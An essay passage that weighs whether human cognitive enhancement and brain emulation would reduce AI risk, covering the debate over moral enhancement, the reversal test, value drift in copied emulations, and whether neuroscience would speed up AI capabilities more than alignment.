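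More than two years after Koene wrote, AI progress shows little sign of stalling. If it does stall, every slow method of enhancement would benefit. Children would have extra decades to grow up, and researchers would have extra decades to run clinical trials and map brains, without anyone having to negotiate or enforce a halt to AI development.

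## Whether a more capable mind would be more dangerous

The last of the argument's five premises is that enhanced or emulated people would make the world safer. If they didn't, the extra decades would not be worth having. There are three reasons to doubt this premise. A cleverer person with the same motives can do more harm. Copying, accelerating and editing an emulated person might make him stop wanting what the original wanted. And brain research, or the enhanced researchers themselves, might speed up dangerous AI before doing any good.

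### One malicious expert among millions

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu gave the best-known argument that raising intelligence alone is dangerous. Their premise was that causing great harm is much easier than doing an equal amount of good. Scientific progress gives small groups, and eventually individuals, the means to kill millions, and enhanced scientists would speed up that progress. Hardly anyone wants to kill millions of people, but among billions there will be a few who do.

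Persson and Savulescu saw the danger from more capable minds as a reason against cognitive enhancement unless moral enhancement came with it. *Moral Enhancement* (Douglas, 2008) defines moral enhancement as a change that should leave a person with better motives than before. Persson and Savulescu doubted that education could do enough to bring this about, and thought that drugs or genetic methods were probably a long way off. The Oxford Martin School's *Too Smart for Our Own Good* quotes their fear that even traditional ways of improving minds might soon allow "a single satanic character" to end all life on Earth.

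The danger could grow quickly, because a general rise in intelligence has its largest effect at the extremes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that designing a deadly virus takes an IQ of 160. On the usual bell curve, about 250,000 of the world's 8 billion people would qualify. If everyone gained 15 points, about 11 million would, or 43 times as many. Suppose also that one person in ten million would try it if they could. The chance that at least one capable person tries is

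1 − e^(−*N* × *p*),

where *N* is the number of capable people and *p* is the share who would try. It rises from 2.5 per cent to 66 per cent. A moral enhancement that halved the share of malicious people would only bring it down to 42 per cent. To cancel out the extra 15 points, malice would have to become 43 times as rare. The calculation helps explain why Persson and Savulescu wanted safe moral enhancement to be compulsory, but it also suggests that no realistic treatment would be good enough.

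However, the same 15 points would give the world 43 times as many people able to design a vaccine, so enhancement makes the world more dangerous only if defenders can't keep up with attackers.

### Flight 253 and the house of cards

Persson and Savulescu noted that a gunman at Virginia Tech killed 32 people within minutes, and argued that people almost never get to save that many lives so fast. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), the bioethicist John Harris called this absurd. He cited Jasper Schuringa, a passenger on Flight 253 to Detroit in December 2009, who overpowered a man trying to blow up the plane with 290 people on board. Harris added that giving 32 children a polio vaccine on sugar lumps takes about as long as the shooting did. Although vaccines take years to develop, semi-automatic pistols did too.

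Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, replied that Schuringa happened to be on a plane with a bomber, whereas anyone with a car can drive into a crowd on any day. Eradicating smallpox took ten years and the cooperation of every country, but terrorists could start an epidemic much faster by releasing the virus in major airports. They compared a life to a house of cards, which falls if someone removes one card but stands only while nearly all of them stay in place. Someone who destroyed all life would also prevent all the good that might have followed, and nobody can do as much good in return, because nobody can guarantee that life will go on for ever.

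Persson and Savulescu argue more convincingly than Harris, at least about extinction. Harris is more convincing about the harm of waiting, since people die every day of diseases that faster science might cure. If enhanced scientists saved an extra million lives a year, that would outweigh an added extinction risk of up to 0.0125 per cent a year (one million divided by 8 billion), counting only people now alive. Anyone who also counts future generations, as Persson and Savulescu do, would accept only a much smaller risk.

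Harris also pointed out that disasters don't require malice. He repeated the astronomer Martin Rees's joke that a global village will have its global village idiots. Better motives would not stop a careless researcher from letting a virus escape, though better judgement might. Persson and Savulescu agreed, and said they had claimed only that moral enhancement was necessary, not sufficient.

They also denied wanting to put cognitive enhancement on hold, since moral enhancement might need the faster scientific progress it would bring. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, had used the same point against them, and Gordon and Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, argue that delaying cognitive enhancement would also delay moral treatments. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) questions whether the two kinds of enhancement can be separated, because thinking well partly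 depends on certain moral goods. The original position is reduced to a recommendation to pursue both and to hurry with moral enhancement.

Making people more moral may be the harder part. Douglas suggested weakening emotions that lead to immoral behaviour, such as an aversion to certain racial groups. Harris doubts that any drug could weaken such aversions and still leave people appalled by torturers. He also objects that people who cannot choose wrongly are no longer free. Persson and Savulescu answer that morally enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most decent people do now, and nobody thinks decent people are less free than others.

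### The reversal test

The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord suspected that many objections to enhancement come from a bias in favour of the way things are. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to check:

1. Someone objects that raising a trait would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether lowering the same trait would have good consequences.
3. If the objector says that lowering it would be bad too, she must believe that the present level is better than any level near it.
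4. Very few of the possible levels can have this property, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one did. She therefore owes a reason for believing it.
5. If she has a good reason, her objection stands. If she doesn't, she probably just prefers what she is used to.

Lead in drinking water lowers children's intelligence, yet hardly anyone would keep it there to reduce the risk of bioterrorism. Anyone who thinks that losing five IQ points would make the world worse therefore has to explain why gaining five would also make it worse, if they object to enhancement. Bostrom and Ord conclude that, judged by its consequences, the case for cognitive enhancement is very strong. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who surveyed the methods of enhancement, condenses this reasoning into a three-line argument that amplification lowers the risk from AI, though he acknowledges that it isn't really a proof.

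Bostrom and Ord strengthened the test with a story. A poison that slightly damages the brain gets into the water supply, and everyone takes a gene therapy that raises their intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people cleverer than they were originally. If it would be silly to undo the therapy then, the objection to raising intelligence probably wasn't about higher intelligence itself. The objection might still have been about the dangers of making the change, which the story leaves out.

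One of the test's weaknesses is that it won't persuade people who accept the reversal. Persson and Savulescu have speculated that technological progress became harmful on balance around the middle of the twentieth century, when it first gave people the means to destroy all life. Someone who believes this can consistently say that it would have been better if physicists had been slightly less gifted.

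A second weakness is that the present level of ability may be best because courts, tax offices and safety regulators have adapted to it. If people became duller, too few might be able to run a nuclear power station safely, and if they became sharper, more could outwit the inspectors. Benson-Tilsen raises this objection against his own argument. But institutions can adapt again, so the objection supports slow change more than no change.

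The best level of intelligence may also depend on a person's other traits. Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The result would be disastrous if the child still had a toddler's self-control, but the child would do little damage with an adult's self-control. Researchers can measure IQ but have no comparable test for wisdom, so enhancement would probably raise IQ and leave any change in wisdom to chance.

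The test also concerns only the direction of a change, not its size. It may show that five more points would be good, but it doesn't address the 105 points above average that Benson-Tilsen hopes for. Bostrom and Ord also assumed a technology that was medically safe and affordable. Clarke (2016) argues that the test applies in fewer situations than they thought, and that they overlooked a way for objectors to meet the burden of proof.

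### Who gets it first, and what they come to want

Benson-Tilsen thinks the danger depends heavily on who has access to enhancement. If only a few people could get it, a group with bad intentions might take control of it, or those few might gradually develop bad intentions. If everyone could get it, the decent majority would become better at restraining people who threaten them. He also argues that achieving good outcomes takes more ideas than causing bad ones. Surgery, for example, requires an understanding of the body, while cutting a patient open requires only a knife. He believes the first superintelligence will allow only one attempt. Such problems depend most on careful thinking in advance, so extra intelligence should help people solve them more than it helps people cause damage.

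The point about access is persuasive for tax fraud but less so for engineered viruses. A majority can restrain a minority only if it finds them in time, and in the calculation above the danger came from giving the extra 15 points to everyone. Equal access would also take time, because new medical technology usually starts out expensive, and a method that works on embryos would put the first families years ahead. Benson-Tilsen accepts that an early group of very intelligent people might form a close community with its own interests, and that people who ignore the reasons for caution about enhancement might ignore other reasons for caution too.

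Their values might also change gradually as their abilities grow. Nobody knows how likely this is, because nobody has met a person seven standard deviations above average in intelligence. A child who grows up far cleverer than her parents, teachers and classmates may have little reason to adopt their values. Benson-Tilsen suspects that loneliness and bullying already push some gifted children towards solitary, ambitious projects such as building AI. He thinks a large generation of gifted children would turn out better because they would have each other for company, though he calls this speculative.

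### A person who can be copied

People behave well partly because of their circumstances. They need other people's help, can be in only one place at a time, and have to live with their neighbours' opinions of them. An emulation sounds much safer than an artificial mind because it would start with a real person's memories and motives, but one that could run ten thousand copies of itself would need fewer allies, and every copy would share its blind spots.

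In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy of emulations in which employers make huge numbers of copies of a few hundred very productive people. He expects many of them to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so a year of experience would take less than nine hours. Hanson doubts that anyone will understand the brain well enough to edit it much, but selection alone can change what a population values, even if no individual's values change. Suppose one copy in a thousand cares about nothing except work, and employers make 10 per cent more copies of this kind than of any other in each round of copying. These copies would make up half the population after 73 rounds, or less than a year and a half at one round a week.

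An owner could also prevent drift by repeatedly restarting an emulation from a saved copy, though this is more disturbing than drift itself. For example, a company could save an emulation while it is rested and loyal, start a copy for each job, and delete the copy before it becomes bored or begins to have doubts. The values would stay fixed, but the owner would have chosen them. *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Carl Shulman, 2010) considers groups of such copies that are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. Shulman thought that these groups might override everyone else's values, but also that they could keep agreements that ordinary people break, which might help solve some global problems.

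Editing an emulation creates another danger, and some edits would be unintentional. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the LessWrong memo that argued emulation would come too late, suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong learning rules could still be coherent. Patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak, whereas changing one amino acid in the enzyme COMT measurably affects how people think. The emulation might therefore be recognisable as the original person and still turn into someone else.

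Benson-Tilsen expects laboratories to fill the gaps in their measurements by training the model until it works. It is much easier to train a model to be useful than to resemble one particular woman. The result might pass for her for half a minute but become less like her every week, as its artificial learning rules change it.

Deliberate self-improvement would make this worse, because she would judge each edit with a mind that earlier edits had changed. If each edit had a 1 per cent chance of changing her values without her noticing, 100 edits would have a 63 per cent chance of doing so at least once.

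### Easier to predict than a machine

An altered person may still be safer than a mind that was never a person. Developers could choose someone with a long record of behaving well under pressure, and people who knew her could say whether the emulation still seemed like her. Psychologists know a good deal about how people react to isolation, flattery and power, but not about how a new kind of mind would react. A mind built from scratch could want almost anything, whereas even the worst tyrants have had recognisable goals, most of which required other people to be alive. The brain's design is also so complicated that an emulation would probably struggle to improve itself quickly.

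In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg thought that emulation would probably be safer if it arrived early, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also thought, with less confidence, that it would be safer to scan brains before fully understanding them, since many people could then become emulations at about the same time. Much of the risk depended on computer security, because a hostile emulation could multiply rapidly if processing time was easy to steal.

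The LessWrong memo's hardware estimates are reassuring in this respect because each extra copy would need thousands of chips, which few thieves could steal, and the first emulations would be too few to form a large force. These protections would weaken as chips improved.

According to the memo, emulations are not obviously more trustworthy than AI, and they would probably reveal little about human values that we couldn't learn more easily from people and language models. When Shulman and Sandberg were writing, emulations were usually compared with an AI that knew nothing about people. Current systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and developers can test them millions of times. But a system can describe human motives very well without having them, so emulations probably still have some advantage.

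The advantage of knowing the original person is greatest for a single unedited emulation running at normal speed, which would be little more useful than that person. Copying, speeding up or editing the emulation to make it more useful also makes knowledge of the original a less reliable guide to how it would behave. In the best safety tests, a laboratory could put thousands of copies through staged temptations and delete them afterwards. If emulations are conscious, this would be cruel treatment of people, and any who found out would have good reason to resent it. *Digital people could make AI safer* presents emulated people as promising, but acknowledges that there is only a small chance of getting them before AI.

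### Faster researchers on both sides

Yudkowsky wants enhanced people to work on alignment, but some of them may prefer to build AI. Suppose today's researchers would need 60 years to solve alignment and 30 to build a dangerous AI. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, those times fall to 30 and 15 years, so the AI still comes first, and 15 years sooner. Alignment would come first only if enhancement sped it up more than twice as much as it sped up AI.

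Benson-Tilsen lists reasons to fear that enhancing human intelligence would advance AI capabilities more than AI safety. Building AI pays better than alignment research and gives quicker results. One discovery leads easily to the next, and many people can work on separate parts. Alignment may depend more on traits that IQ tests measure badly. Enhancement would also help most with research that depends on difficult ideas, including theoretical work on new kinds of AI. That work needs only ordinary computers, so regulators would find it much harder to detect than a giant data centre. Persuading the public and legislators depends less on difficult ideas, so regulation might fall behind.

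His replies are mostly about motives. He argues that if millions of brilliant people were curing diseases and making everyone richer, there would be less reason to gamble on superintelligence. The leaders of AI companies don't want to die, and cleverer ones might see the danger sooner. AI researchers would also find it harder to dismiss warnings from people plainly more able than themselves.

One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's work estimated that about 11 million people have an IQ above 145, though the true figure is probably lower, and noted that almost none of them are doing anything about the danger from AI. Benson-Tilsen suspects that good strategic judgement needs both high intelligence and other, rarer traits. If so, raising intelligence would make the few people with those traits more effective, but would not produce many more of them.

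His two sets of arguments also conflict over who should have access to enhancement. He thinks alignment benefits mainly from a few extremely able people, while AI development also benefits from many moderately able ones. A modest improvement for everyone would then be the fairest form of enhancement but the worst for AI risk. Limiting enhancement to a few geniuses might be better for alignment, but it would bring back the danger of a small group having too much power.

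### Useful parts before a whole brain

Research on emulation could help AI developers even if no emulation ever ran. Benson-Tilsen's argument for this has four steps:

1. Laboratories will learn to emulate the brain gradually, one kind of cell, circuit or learning rule at a time.
2. A human emulation is safe only if nearly all of these parts are right, including the ones behind compassion and self-control.
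3. An AI developer doesn't need all of them. A few parts that make learning more powerful would be enough, and ordinary training could supply the rest.
4. Dangerous AI will therefore become possible before a trustworthy emulation does.

A team might build a working model of a mouse's cortex as a step towards a human one. The mouse model itself would be harmless, but another company could make the cortex many times larger and train it on whatever it liked, with none of the instincts that make mice or people sociable. Benson-Tilsen thinks that solving between 5 and 95 per cent of the problems of emulation would do harm, and that a project is much more likely to stop in that range than to finish. Secrecy is unlikely to help, because the work needs many specialists over many years.

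He is probably right that the parts would come first, but it is less certain that they would be useful to AI developers. A detailed copy of a circuit may be too slow to be worth using, and engineers have often found that a simpler method does the same job better. Some investors evidently disagree. According to Benson-Tilsen, a company called Flourish has $500 million and hopes to find the brain's "core algorithm".

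### Mapping wiring or working out how brains learn

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, agrees that aiming directly at emulation could be harmful, but he is enthusiastic about connectomes because of a theory about how the brain divides its work. In this theory, the cortex and a few other regions learn almost everything from experience, using much the same methods throughout. The hypothalamus and brainstem contain inborn circuits for drives such as hunger, fear and, he believes, the social instincts behind compassion. In machine learning terms, the inborn circuits calculate rewards and the cortex learns from them.

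Byrnes wants neuroscientists to understand the brain's rewards long before they understand its learning methods. If they understand the learning methods first, developers will be able to build powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it care about anyone. Most researchers with a talent for algorithms now study the cortex.

Byrnes argues that a connectome would change this balance. In the cortex, it mostly records what the animal has learned and gives only indirect clues to how the learning happened. Scientists already have a vast literature on the cortex and the MICrONS map of a cubic millimetre of it, so a whole-brain map would add little there. It would help more with the inborn circuits, which consist of thousands of small groups of neurons, each with its own job. Byrnes estimates that researchers work out about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take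 300 years, and a map could show which ones to study first.

He is much less worried that somebody will copy a brain without understanding it. He says a modern computer could not simulate every transistor in the 1972 game *Pong* at normal speed, and neurons are more complicated than transistors. For the same reason, he has supported Eon Systems' plan to map brains but doubts its plan to simulate them.

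Benson-Tilsen finds the case for connectomes somewhat plausible. But a map of the whole brain includes the cortex, and once a laboratory publishes it, anyone can use it to build a partial emulation. He also doubts that knowledge of human drives would be enough to align a mind that can rewrite itself. Their underlying disagreement is about strategy. Benson-Tilsen mainly wants to delay superintelligence, so he considers even a small acceleration a serious harm. Byrnes doesn't believe anyone can stop basic research everywhere, and would accept a small acceleration in return for a real advance in alignment.

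Byrnes's distinction is useful even if his theory is only partly right, because it separates projects that are all called "neuroscience". Counting synapses in the hypothalamus is far from anything an AI company could use, while recording how neurons in the cortex change as an animal learns is much closer. An emulation that had to learn would need those same recordings.

### AI progress without brain data

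Recent AI progress has drawn very little on new data about the brain. Convolutional networks, including those that traced the fly's neurons, were based partly on studies of the visual cortex from around 1960. The language models and agents of 2026 came from more computing power, more text and better training methods. AI companies evidently don't need a connectome to advance quickly. If they reach superintelligence in the next few years, brain research will have had almost no effect on when it happened.

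This weakens the worry as long as progress continues at its present pace. It is less informative about what would happen if neuroscientists worked out how the cortex learns. Benson-Tilsen explains the lack of borrowing by saying that neuroscience hasn't yet had much worth borrowing, which is hard to refute. People still learn from far fewer examples than language models do, so the brain may well use methods that AI companies would want.

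The worry is also strongest when emulation would be most valuable, which is when AI progress has stalled or governments have halted it. A learning method taken from the brain could then restart AI development. A halt that covered only data centres would not prevent this, because a neuroscience laboratory could discover the method and publish it.
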